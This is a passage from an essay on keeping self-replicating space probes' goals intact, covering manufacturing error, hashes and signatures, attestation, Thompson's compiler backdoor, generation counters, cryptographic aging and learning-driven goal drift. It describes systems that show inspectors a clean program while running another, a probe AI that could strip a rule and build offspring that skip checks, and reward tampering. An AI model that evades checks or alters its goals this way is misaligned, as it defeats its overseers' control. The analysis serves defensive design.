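Kowald argues that accuracy takes time because a strict factory rejects more parts and must build more inspection machines. A probe that accepts lower quality can be smaller and copy itself sooner. He puts the lifespan of intelligent creatures at a few thousand years at most, even if they have abolished ageing. Even an error-free probe needs 40,000 years to get 200 light-years away, so its builders would care mainly about nearby stars. They would choose a quick, inaccurate design and accept that the line of copies would die out.

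This assumes that the quickest design is below the accuracy threshold. Kowald draws a curve with its minimum below the threshold but has no data to show where the minimum actually lies. Bad tools also slow a factory down, as his equation for T(n) implies, so the quickest design might be accurate enough to last.

His model can at least be used to estimate how much extra time would be worth spending on accuracy. A stable probe, whose function never declines, could take longer to make each copy and still reach a given distance as soon as probes that decline.

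| Distance | Time for Kowald's declining probes | Building time per copy at which a stable probe would tie |
|---|---|---|
| 25 light-years | 5,300 years | 560 years |
| 50 light-years | 11,600 years | 660 years |
| 100 light-years | 29,000 years | 950 years |
| 200 light-years | 143,500 years | 3,100 years |

Builders who care about the first 25 light-years should choose the inaccurate probe only if stability adds more than about 13 percent to the original 500 years. For the first 100 light-years, it would have to add 90 percent. Kowald doesn't estimate how much time stability would add, so his conclusion may not hold even for the short-lived builders he has in mind.

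This argument is weaker for civilisations that plan further ahead. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, points out that an old civilisation would eventually have to leave its dying star, and that a long-lived culture may come to consist of machines. Such builders would have reasons to care about results 100,000 years away. Kowald's argument requires every civilisation in the galaxy to make the same choice, and a single exception could fill the galaxy with probes.

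### Keeping the tools accurate

Ellery's brief, direct answer to Kowald is that codes can protect a probe's design, while precision measurement and calibration can protect its manufacturing. He gives no figures, but measurement should help.

Suppose each probe makes its length gauge by copying its parent's, with an error of one micron each time. After 20,000 copies, random errors would typically add up to about 0.14 millimetres. If every error were in the same direction, the total would be 20 millimetres, enough to ruin almost any machine. A probe can avoid this by setting its gauge from physical constants instead. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) explains that the international system of units has defined all its base units by constants of nature since 2019. The second is defined by the frequency of a transition in caesium atoms, and the metre by the second and the speed of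 light. That frequency and the speed of light are the same at every star, so a gauge set this way has the same one-micron error in the 20,000th generation as in the first, which makes its α zero in Orgel's formula.

The probe still has to build the clock and the laser, and either could be faulty. Two instruments of different designs would help, because they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

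Some kinds of precision can be achieved without a reference standard. For example, machinists can make flat plates by grinding three rough ones against each other in pairs. Two plates can fit together if one bulges and the other is hollow, but all three can fit each other only if they are flat. The finished plates are flatter than anything the machinist started with. A probe that stores such procedures along with its part designs can rebuild a worn workshop to its original accuracy, if enough of the workshop still works to carry them out.

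Inspection catches most of the parts that still come out faulty. If 5 percent of parts are faulty and a test misses one faulty part in 100, about one accepted part in 1,900 is bad. Adding a second test with the same miss rate cuts this to about one in 190,000, as long as the tests don't miss the same parts. Two tests that use the same misadjusted gauge would share its errors.

### A metallurgist's objections

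All of these remedies assume that a probe can make good materials from an asteroid. Peter Marinko, who had a career in industrial process engineering, doubts this in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). Processing plants on Earth use gravity, water and air to concentrate ore, and an asteroid has almost none of these. Extracting the metal then takes a furnace with a heat-resistant lining, which itself has to be made in a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that works through this circular dependency process by process.

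He also thinks engineers have been too casual about the parts a probe could not make for itself. A NASA study in 1980 assumed that a factory could produce 90 to 96 percent of its own components and would bring the rest from home as "vitamins". Those include the hardest parts to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation. The probe also has to arrive in working order after a journey of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and engineers have no experience of machines running for much more than 50 years. Solder joints slowly change, tin grows whiskers that can short a circuit, and the repair equipment ages too.

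In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) accepted several corrections from readers. Carbon for insulation is common in space, though thinly spread in the rock. A magnetic field can suspend molten metal while a coil heats it, so melting doesn't require a lined furnace, although extracting metal from its oxide still does. One reader from the industry thought a decade or two of development might solve the lining problem, which Marinko called a fair estimate. Neither had a solution for semiconductors.

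One of his examples shows that measuring a part's dimensions can miss a defect inside it. Steelmakers keep specks of oxide out of their metal because a speck a few microns wide can start a crack in a loaded bearing. In weak gravity, molten steel and rock may not separate cleanly. A bearing made from that steel could have the right diameter and still break, so the probe would have to test it under load or scan its interior. Readers suggested spinning the factory to create artificial gravity, which might solve the problem but would add machinery to copy.

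Another reader proposed a mother factory that would travel between stars with a stock of the parts it can't make. Marinko liked the idea but noted that the number of possible generations is limited to the stock divided by the amount each copy uses. That is right if each machine builds only one copy, so a supply for 20 copies allows 20 generations. If each machine builds two, the copies have to share the stock, and the same supply allows only three complete generations (2 + 4 + 8 = 14, and the next generation would need 16 more).

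Marinko's case still rests on his judgement as an experienced engineer, not on numbers. In July 2026 he had only begun a detailed audit of a virtual probe, listing every component it could not make. Ellery, by contrast, expects self-replicating machines fairly soon. If Marinko is right, goal drift would be less of a worry, because the lines of descent would be short and the chips that store and check a probe's goals would come from a factory at home that people could inspect.

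Marinko also considered the objection that life copies itself without any of this equipment. He argued that cells can do so because they tolerate enormous error, lose most of their offspring and have had billions of years. Engineers who accepted the same conditions could no longer predict what their machines would become.

### Which faults reach the goals

Most manufacturing faults would not change a probe's goals. A cracked bearing or a leaking furnace may stop the probe from reproducing, but if it does reproduce, its offspring receives the same stored goals.

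Faults in the hardware that reads and checks those goals are more dangerous. For example, a broken address line in a new memory could make a request for one block return another. The returned block would be intact, so its error-correcting code would detect no error, but it might contain an old version of the probe's rules. Including each block's address in its check bits would expose the mistake. A bad decoder could also misread a perfect file the same way every time, and if the probe saved the result, it would pass the misreading on.

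If the circuit that compares two files breaks and always reports a match, the probe will still mine and build as well as any other, and the fault will stay hidden until the circuit checks an altered file. Redundancy reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 2005 analysis of programmable chips that ran three copies of a circuit and took a vote. Up to 13 percent of radiation-induced errors could escape the vote, because radiation can also corrupt the memory that sets how the chip is wired.

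If a faulty checker approves an altered file, the damage can persist in later probes, because even a perfect checker in the next probe would protect the altered version. About one in 1,000 chips that Google examined in its data centres was defective. If the same share of checkers approved everything, and one copy in a million had altered goals, about 282 altered sets of goals would get through in 282 billion copies. A second checker with the same failure rate would reduce the expected number to about 0.3, but only if the two fail independently.

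A line of probes in slow decline, like Kowald's, would be especially exposed to undetected errors. His building and travel times add up to about 324,000 years before the last copy, and for more than 260,000 of those years the newest probes work at about a fifth of the original capacity or less. If the checkers wear out with the rest of the probe, badly checked probes would keep reproducing for most of that time. Builders who want a line to end would do better to use the generation counter that Ellery and Eiben proposed, which can stop the probes while their checks still work.

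A parent can also test each new checker before releasing the offspring, by giving it deliberately altered files and scrapping it if it approves any. This would catch a circuit that always reports a match, but could miss one that fails only on a rare pattern of bits, as many defective processors in data centres do.

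## Proving that a copy is genuine

Before a probe releases a copy of itself, it must check that the copy's memory contains the goals the original designers chose. Comparing that memory with its own would reveal any differences, but not an error they share. The probe therefore needs a reference that has not changed since launch, and cryptography can make one short enough to build into every probe's hardware.

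### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Flipping one bit of a terabyte file changes about half of those 256 bits, in a pattern that nobody can predict without computing the hash. A hash can therefore catch errors that an error-correcting code misses, such as a word wrongly corrected to another valid word, or an intact block from an old version of the file.

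A randomly corrupted file has a chance of 2^-256, or about 10^-77, of producing the right 256-bit hash. If 10^11 probes each checked a corrupted file every day for a billion years, they would make about 4 × 10^22 checks. Even with 10^40 checks, the chance that any bad file got through would be about 10^-37. A 32-bit checksum would pass about one corrupted file in 4.3 billion.

Forgers are more dangerous than accidental errors because they can keep changing a file until its hash matches. With a 256-bit hash, matching an existing file takes about 2^256 attempts. Finding any two files with the same hash takes about 2^128, because each new file could match any of the earlier ones. Such a pair is useful only to someone who helps write the original, since they could submit the harmless file for approval and swap in the other one later. If 10^11 probes each tried a trillion files a second, they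 would find a pair in about 100 million years but would need about 4 × 10^46 years to match a given file. With a 512-bit hash, finding a pair would also take about 4 × 10^46 years.

### Signatures

A hash kept next to a file does not stop forgery, because anyone who replaces the file can replace the hash too. The builders could burn the hash into read-only memory, but then the probe could never accept a new version. Digital signatures allow new versions without letting the probe approve versions of its own. The builders sign each version's hash with a private key that stays at home, and the probe checks the signature with a public key it carries.

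RSA, a signature scheme from 1977, lets a probe check that a file came from its builders. Suppose the builders choose the primes 3 and 11 and publish their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. From the two primes, they work out a private exponent, 7, that reverses the public one. To sign a file whose hash is 4, they raise 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divide by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The probe cubes 16 to get 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the file's hash, so the signature is valid. A forger would need the private exponent, and the only known way to get it from the public key is to factor 33. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are much harder to factor.

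A probe made after 20,000 rounds of copying checks its design against the same signature as the first offspring did, so the reference does not degrade over generations. The builders' key thus provides a fixed reference for data, as physical constants do for a length gauge.

### Checking one offspring

Suppose a probe has just finished building its first offspring at an asteroid. While the offspring is still switched off, the parent reads its memory directly, computes the hash and checks the builders' signature. This shows that the right file is in storage, but not that the offspring will run it.

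Secure start-up checks the offspring's software in stages. When the offspring switches on, its processor first runs a small program in read-only memory. That program checks the signature on the next program and starts it only if the signature is valid. The second program checks the third in the same way, and so on up to the software that contains the goals. If any check fails, the machine stops.

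The parent can then use remote attestation, in which a machine proves to another what software it runs. The offspring has a security chip with its own private key and a register that records each program before it starts. If R is the register's value and H the hash function, the new value is

R′ = H(R, H(program))

A register in the offspring's chip records which programs have run. Software can add to this record but cannot reset it without restarting the machine, so a bad program cannot erase the evidence that it ran. The parent sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value. The parent compares the value with the one it expects. Because the number is new each time, the offspring cannot pass by replaying an old answer.

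The parent also has to know that the answer came from a genuine chip. On Earth, a chip's manufacturer vouches for its key by signing a certificate. A probe's chip is made by its parent, so each generation has to vouch for the next. If one parent in a million certifies a faulty chip, a lineage of 20,000 generations has about a 2 percent chance of including such a parent. The original builders can avoid this problem for the design by signing it themselves, but they cannot sign the keys of chips that do not exist yet.

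Keeping a private key in every probe also creates a risk of theft. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, guesses that extracting a key from the kind of security chip found in ordinary computers costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. Anyone who captured a probe might be able to extract its key and build impostors that other probes would accept as genuine.

### What a pass proves

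If the offspring passes the check, its bits match the reference, but the reference itself could be wrong. If the builders wrote a rule that protects inhabited planets but forgot inhabited moons, every probe would pass the check and still carry the mistake.

The match also does not prove that the hardware runs those bits correctly, or that the machine runs the file it shows to an inspector. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a system that hands over a clean program for inspection and runs a different one. Switching the machine off and reading its storage directly defeats this trick, which is why the parent in the example starts that way. But the system could keep the clean program in storage and alter it as it loads. To catch that, the inspector has to check the loading software too, and then whatever runs the loading software.

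Finally, attestation only covers the software as it was at start-up. If the offspring then learns for five centuries, its original file will still have the right hash. The parent could include the learned data in the hash, but then any learning would make the check fail, whether it improved how the offspring runs a furnace or changed its goals.

### Thompson's compiler

Every check so far relies on some other part of the machine. The start-up program checks the software, but nothing checks the start-up program when the machine switches on. A component or key that all other checks rely on, but that is not itself checked at start-up, is called a root of trust. The offspring's roots of trust include the read-only start-up program, the builders' public key and the circuit that computes hashes. The parent can inspect these before it releases the offspring, but only with equipment that its own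 parent built.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a flaw could hide in such a chain. His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so an existing compiler has to translate each new one.

He began with a harmless example. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, which has the character code 11. They write 11 in the compiler's source code and compile it once. After that, they can replace the number with the symbol, because the existing compiler already translates the symbol to 11. The number no longer appears in the source code, but every later compiler inherits it.

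Thompson used the same method to hide a back door. He altered the compiler so that, when it translated the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. He then made it recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into any new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone reading the source would then find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler.

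In von Neumann's scheme, an inherited change normally occurs in the description, but Thompson's flaw is in the constructor, which passes it on when it builds the next constructor. A probe with such a flaw could still have an error-free description with a valid signature. Thompson warned that flaws are harder to find in lower-level code, and that one in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

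Accounts differ on whether Thompson's own flaw stayed hidden. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, says that it subverted another group at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked, and that nobody ever detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a page of online notes, says that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, because the flaw mishandled a piece of its own text. While investigating, the group rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code and removed the flaw by accident. If the notes are right, an error in how the flaw copied itself exposed the attack.

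### Compiling twice

Wheeler's dissertation formally proves a method, which he calls diverse double-compiling, for catching this kind of flaw. The method needs a second compiler, written independently of the first. Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in 1998.

An inspector can test a suspect compiler, A, using an independent compiler, T. In the simplest case, A's makers say they compiled A's source code with an earlier build of A. The inspector first compiles that source code with T, which produces a compiler, X. X's instructions will differ from A's because T translates differently, but X should behave as the source code specifies. The inspector then uses X to compile the same source code again, producing Y. If A is genuine, A and Y should be identical to the last bit, because compilers that behave the same way produced them from the same source. If A contains a hidden flaw that X lacks,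 A and Y will differ.

Wheeler tried this on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small one with a deliberate flaw. T can be slow and limited, since it only has to compile A's source code. It can also have flaws, even deliberate ones, as long as they don't affect that compilation. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant matching flaws in A and T without knowing which compiler the inspector would choose as T. The method also detects compilers that corrupt their output at random.

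A match shows only that A does what its source code specifies, so somebody still has to read the source code. The inspector also has to trust the program that compares A with Y.

A probe's builders could send a second compiler, small and slow, and use it only for checking. The hardware is a harder problem because both compilers would run on processors from the same factory. Wheeler discusses this for RepRap, a 3D printer that can print many of its own parts. An inspector can examine a large printed part directly, but computer chips are complex enough to hide a flaw like Thompson's. In principle, an inspector could use an electron microscope to compare a chip with its design. However, real chips all have small harmless defects, so the comparison could raise many false alarms, and approving one chip would provide no evidence about the next.

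Wheeler thinks that hardware is much less likely than software to subvert its successors, because machines that make hardware usually work at too low a level to recognise what they are making. This argument applies less well to a probe's factory than to ordinary machine tools, because computers would run the factory. But random damage is very unlikely to produce a flaw that recognises its own successor and reinserts itself, since that takes skilled programming. If nobody is trying to subvert the probes, ordinary faults in the checkers are a more serious problem than Thompson's attack.

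### Blueprints that one error ruins

Because a checker can break, another approach is to design the machine so that an altered copy cannot reproduce, even if no checker detects the alteration.

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, developed guidelines for molecular machines in 1999 and 2000. It recommended that any replicator carrying a description of its own manufacture should encrypt it "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". A machine that inherited a single wrong bit would decrypt its instructions into noise and could not build anything. Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, reprint them in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

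In von Neumann's scheme, a machine with an altered component D, and so an altered goal, can still reproduce. Encrypting D together with the instructions for the constructor and copier would close this gap, because an error in the goal would also destroy the instructions for building.

The guidelines do not specify a cipher, and many common ones would not work. Some combine the file with a stream of random-looking bits, so one wrong bit in the encrypted file becomes one wrong bit in the decrypted file, and an altered rule would still be readable. In others, one wrong bit scrambles only a 16-byte block, which could erase part of a goal and leave the factory instructions intact. The builders would need a transformation in which every decrypted bit depends on every encrypted bit.

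Such a cipher also makes small errors much more damaging, so the probe should apply its error-correcting code to the encrypted file and correct any errors before decrypting it. Even if one copy in a thousand contained an uncorrected error, the parent would only have to discard it and make another.

Encryption does much less to prevent deliberate changes. A probe has to decrypt its blueprint to build from it, so it must carry the key. The AI that runs the probe could decrypt the file, remove a rule and encrypt the result, and the offspring would find nothing wrong. A signature would expose the change only if the offspring checked it, since the private key needed to sign the altered file is at home. A probe that controls its own factory could build offspring that skip this check, and the time saved might let them multiply faster.

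Other safeguards in the guidelines include audit trails, built-in termination dates, and making replication depend on an artificial ingredient or a broadcast signal. Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps too cautious overall, but he found encryption the most interesting idea because it could stop one replicator from hijacking another. He wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses.

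### A counter that runs out

A termination date can also be a generation counter like the one Ellery and Eiben suggested. In 2022 Ellery worked out a design modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides.

Ellery adds a tail of blank cells to the machine's magnetic core memory. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail, and its offspring get equally short tails. When no cells remain, copying stops. With two offspring per round, a tail of 13 cells limits the population to 3^13, or about 1.6 million machines. Ellery prefers removing a cell to changing a stored number because he considers it more robust.

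The design is simplest when a machine builds one offspring per round. If it builds two, both need tails of the same length, so the machine must not remove another cell from its own tail between them. It therefore needs a second counter, perhaps a simple switch, to track whether it has built one or two. If that switch sticks, the machine can keep building offspring without shortening its tail. Ellery compares this with cancer. Most cells stop dividing when their telomeres run out, but 85 to 90 percent of human tumours have active telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres.

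The failure is worse if it is inherited. If only the parent's switch is stuck, the parent keeps building offspring, but each has a working switch and a limited tail, so the population grows steadily rather than exponentially. If the fault is in the stored instructions for building the switch, every descendant inherits it, and nothing limits the population's growth. A factory that can build a tail of nine cells can also build one of 13, so an error that gave every offspring a full-length tail would have the same effect as telomerase.

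Reaching the population limit takes about 1.6 million copyings. If each copying had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an inherited counter failure, there would be about an 80 percent chance of at least one runaway line. Ellery adds a last safeguard, a stored computer virus that activates when a machine starts a third offspring in one round. It overwrites the connection strengths in the machine's neural networks so that they only output their own values. He considered setting every connection to zero instead, but feared that metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits.

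This kind of counter suits a lunar factory better than an interstellar probe. A lineage that crosses the galaxy in 20,000 copyings needs a tail of at least 20,000 cells. With two offspring per round, a tail that long would allow 3^20,000 machines, a number with more than 9,500 digits, so the counter would put no practical limit on the population. The counter also does not check the machines' goals, so a variant with altered goals could keep copying itself until its tail ran out.

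### How cryptography ages

A broken signature scheme would still detect accidental damage, because being able to factor large numbers doesn't make a randomly damaged file any more likely to match its signature. But to stop forgers, a scheme must remain unbroken for as long as the probes last, and events in autumn 2026 suggest that this will be difficult.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) records that Stephen Weis used the AI model Claude to factor a 270-digit (896-bit) RSA challenge number into two primes on 19 September. This was the second factoring record in 16 days, although 2,048-bit numbers are still out of reach for ordinary computers, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had lowered the cost of forging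 signatures made with 1,024-bit keys.

A large quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length, along with elliptic-curve signatures, a more compact alternative. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how NIST, the US standards agency, will replace both. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST's standards will disallow both after 2035. RSA will then be 58 years old, whereas a probe of Freitas's design would take a thousand years to build its first copy.

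ML-DSA, one replacement signature scheme, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with the size n of the lattice's building blocks than anyone had expected. For a fixed number of blocks, it grows roughly like n^(log n). If n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, a running time of 2^n grows from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048, while one of n^(log₂ n) grows only from 2^100 to 2^121.

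The algorithm does not break ML-DSA. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the standards use blocks far too small for it to help. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, so older attacks still need far less computation. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for less structured and less efficient lattice schemes.

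A separate set of discoveries is still secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies told US officials of findings that weaken some cryptography now in use, although officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticizes the government for not saying which systems are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the wording of the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed.

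If he is right, the problem also affects the hardware that performs attestation. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and the 256-bit elliptic curve P-256. Owners can update the software around the chip, but they have to buy a new chip to use a stronger scheme. A probe could build its offspring a better chip only if it had a design for one and a way to know the design was genuine.

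### Signatures made from hashes

Builders choosing one scheme for a very long mission might prefer signatures that rely only on a hash function. In the simplest version, which Leslie Lamport described in 1979, the signer creates two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits in a file's hash. The public key consists of the hashes of all 512 numbers. To sign a file, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit of the file's hash is 0 and the second if it is 1. A probe checks the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the corresponding hashes in the public key.

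To forge a signature for a different file, someone would need secret numbers that the signer never revealed, and could get them only by running the hash function backwards. Better methods for factoring or solving lattice problems would not help. A quantum computer could shorten a search of 2^256 attempts, but only to about 2^128 steps.

However, each key is safe for only one signature, because every further signature reveals more of the secret numbers. After five signatures with the same key, both numbers are public for all but about 16 of the 256 pairs, and a forger needs only about 65,000 attempts to find a file they can sign with the revealed numbers. Later schemes combine many one-time keys under a single public key. NIST standardised one of them, SLH-DSA, in 2024, but its signatures are much larger than those of ML-DSA.

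Neither problem matters much for a probe whose design never changes. The builders need to sign the design only once, and a 16-kilobyte public key and an 8-kilobyte signature add little to a terabyte of instructions.

Hash functions also become less secure over time. Researchers produced two files with the same MD5 hash in 2004, 12 years after its publication, and did the same for its successor, SHA-1, in 2017. But those attacks required control over both files. A forger of a probe's original design would have to match the hash of a file that someone else had already fixed, which the attacks did not do.

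### Replaceable keys

On Earth, the usual answer to ageing cryptography is to make it easy to replace. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the events of the autumn made this agility the real measure of readiness. A probe could do the same by accepting a new public key signed with the old key.

Anyone who breaks the old signature scheme can sign a new key just as the builders can. Suppose mathematicians at home discover a weakness and immediately send new keys to a probe 100 light-years away. The message would take 100 years to arrive, so a forger closer to the probe who made the same discovery could get a key there first. The probe would then install the forger's key and reject the builders' message as a forgery. If the builders' civilisation died out, only forged updates could still arrive.

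Requiring signatures from several schemes would help, since a forger would have to break them all, but not for long if schemes kept failing at a steady rate. Suppose each scheme has an even chance of surviving a century, independently of the others. After ten centuries, a given scheme has about one chance in a thousand of being intact, and a probe that required ten different signatures would have about a 1 percent chance of still being protected by at least one. The failure rate may well fall, because a scheme that has survived centuries of attack by capable AI systems is probably safer than a new one, but nobody has enough history to estimate how much it would fall.

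A probe that accepts no updates avoids forged ones, but it can never replace a weak check or correct a mistake. Its builders could instead fix the hash of its goals in read-only memory and allow signed updates to everything else, such as navigation and mining. A forger who broke the signature scheme could then take control of mining but could not replace the goals. This division would be hard to make in a neural network, where the same weights encode both skills and goals. Even in a simpler machine, a forged navigation program could mislead a probe whose goals were intact.

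## How goals can change without a copying error

A probe can pass every hash and signature check and still come to pursue goals its builders would have rejected. A program that learns is supposed to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that error correction does not prevent unpredictable changes when a machine correctly processes new information.

People's goals change when they are starving, get older, come under pressure from others, or hear a new fact or argument. An AI's designers might be able to leave out hunger, ageing and sensitivity to pressure, but a probe would still have to learn new facts to find ore and make repairs in places nobody has seen.

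### Goals in a file and goals in the weights

Designers might keep a machine's goals in a separate file that learning never touches. If this works, storing the file with enough redundancy is enough to preserve the goals. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and humans were the only general intelligence that existed when Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman were writing. If a machine's values are made up in the same way, learning about one thing can change how much it cares about another.

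A toy example shows how. Suppose a probe scores possible mining sites on two features and mines those with a positive score:

score = 2 × metal − 5 × structure

Structure measures how regular the shapes at the site are, and its negative weight keeps the probe away from towns. The probe then finds a crystal deposit with one unit of metal and one of structure. The formula gives it −3, but samples show that it is worth +3. A standard learning rule divides the correction of 6 equally between the two weights:

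score = 5 × metal − 2 × structure

The crystal now scores 3, as it should. But a town with one unit of metal and two of structure, which used to score −8, now scores +1, so the probe would mine it. This happened because one number encoded both a belief about ore and a restraint on the probe. No bit flipped by accident, and the learning rule worked as its designers intended.

A protected file could hold the rule "never mine a town" separately from the network's weights. The probe would still have to recognise towns, and it might learn from the crystal that regular shapes are weak evidence of inhabitants. It would then apply the same rule to fewer places. But the file would preserve the original wording, so a fresh copy of the original software could read it and compare its interpretation with the probe's. If the goals are in the weights, the builders have only an older snapshot of the whole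 network to compare with.

Another option is to define the goal by raw sensor readings, so that it does not depend on the machine's concepts. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, rejects this because builders care about the world, and readings are only a stand-in that the machine may learn to manipulate. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. Sensor readings also work poorly for a self-replicating probe, because each generation builds new sensors and de Blanc's method does not cover a change of sensors.

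### When the concepts change

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a new model that lacks something its goal refers to, the goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is a machine that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it needs a new way to decide which states of the room are good.

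De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into a mixture of old ones and value it accordingly. If φ(s, t) is the share of new state t that the agent matches to old state s, and U is the old measure of value, then the new value is

U′(t) = Σ φ(s, t) × U(s)

where the sum covers all the old states. To find φ, a computer searches for translations in both directions that let each model imitate the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. The better this matches the new model's own prediction, the better the translation. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

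He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right end, which agrees with common sense.

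The same translation gives a stranger result for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, that position would still be worth 1, but the middle one would now have a value of about 0.5 that nobody chose.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The search found several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. Two probes with identical goal files and discoveries might therefore end up with different translations because their searches began at different points.

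A harder case is a probe with orders to protect people. Suppose its model includes only people with living bodies, and it then finds a computer running uploaded minds, which are detailed simulations of human brains. Like the people in the probe's model, an upload can talk, remember its childhood and ask for help. Unlike them, it does not breathe. They die permanently if their air runs out, but an upload that stops when its power is cut starts again when the power is restored. There may also be ten copies of it.

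De Blanc's approach would match an upload with whatever in the old model behaves most like it. An upload answers the probe's questions as a person would, but keeps running like a machine when the probe removes the air. Whether the probe matches it with a person or a machine therefore depends on which actions the old model covered, and the builders probably did not choose those with uploads in mind.

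The choice could determine whom the probe saves. Suppose it finds a habitat with 1,000 ordinary people and a computer with a million uploads, and it can supply power to only one of them. If it values each upload at a fraction w of a person, it will save the computer whenever 1,000,000 × w is more than 1,000. Raising w from zero to 0.002 would therefore reverse its decision. If uploads counted fully and the goal was to protect as many people as possible, the probe could also fill the computer with copies of a single upload and count each copy as another person protected.

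### Drift or a correct reading?

A change of this kind is goal drift only if the original goals would not justify it, and the word "people" in a file is not enough to determine whether they would. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests three ways to tell.

The simplest test for drift is to compare the later version's aims with the original wording. If the builders had written "people, with or without bodies", a probe that erased uploaded minds to save power would clearly have drifted.

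If the wording does not settle the matter, an earlier version of the AI can judge the later one from a short, accurate summary of what the later version wants or how it reached its conclusion. If the earlier version is confident that the later one has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the later version has probably drifted. The verdict depends heavily on who writes the summary, since "it let 1,000 people suffocate to keep a computer running" and "it saved a million people instead of a thousand" could describe the same decision. An uninformed judge may also reject a correct conclusion. Someone who had never heard of surgery would be sure that a doctor who cuts a patient open had broken a rule against harming people.

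Builders can also look for judgements that depend on something the AI considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. They could start 100 copies of the original and have half talk to the uploads first and the other half inspect the hardware first. If 48 copies in one group and 5 in the other decide that uploads are people, the order largely determines the answer. But even if all 100 agree, they could be making the same mistake, since they all started with the same concepts.

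Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that when the copies cannot settle a question, they choose an option that may not be the best but is certainly not catastrophic. In the example, the probe could pause the uploads, store their data safely and power the habitat, because it can restart an upload later but cannot revive someone who has suffocated.

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes higher-level goals that either lead an AI towards a fixed set of goals or let its goals evolve at a measured pace. Slow change gives people time to notice it, but does not limit how far the goals can eventually move. If each revision replaces 0.1 percent of the remaining original judgements, less than 1 percent of the original set is left after 5,000 revisions.

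The version that aims for stability uses the contraction mapping theorem. If every revision brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed percentage, repeated revisions lead to the same end point from anywhere. Suppose x measures how much a probe values wildlife, and each revision replaces x with 0.5x + 0.4. Then x approaches 0.8 whether it started at 0.1 or 0.9. The final value is stable, but it depends only on the revision rule, not on the original goal. Builders would have to design the rule to end at the goal they wanted.

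### Successors that machines design

Omohundro argues that almost any capable system will try to preserve its goals, because a future version with different goals would work against the present ones. For an agent that loves books, for example, acquiring the goal of burning them would be about the worst change it could make, judged by its present goals. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely and write their goals down explicitly before changing their own code.

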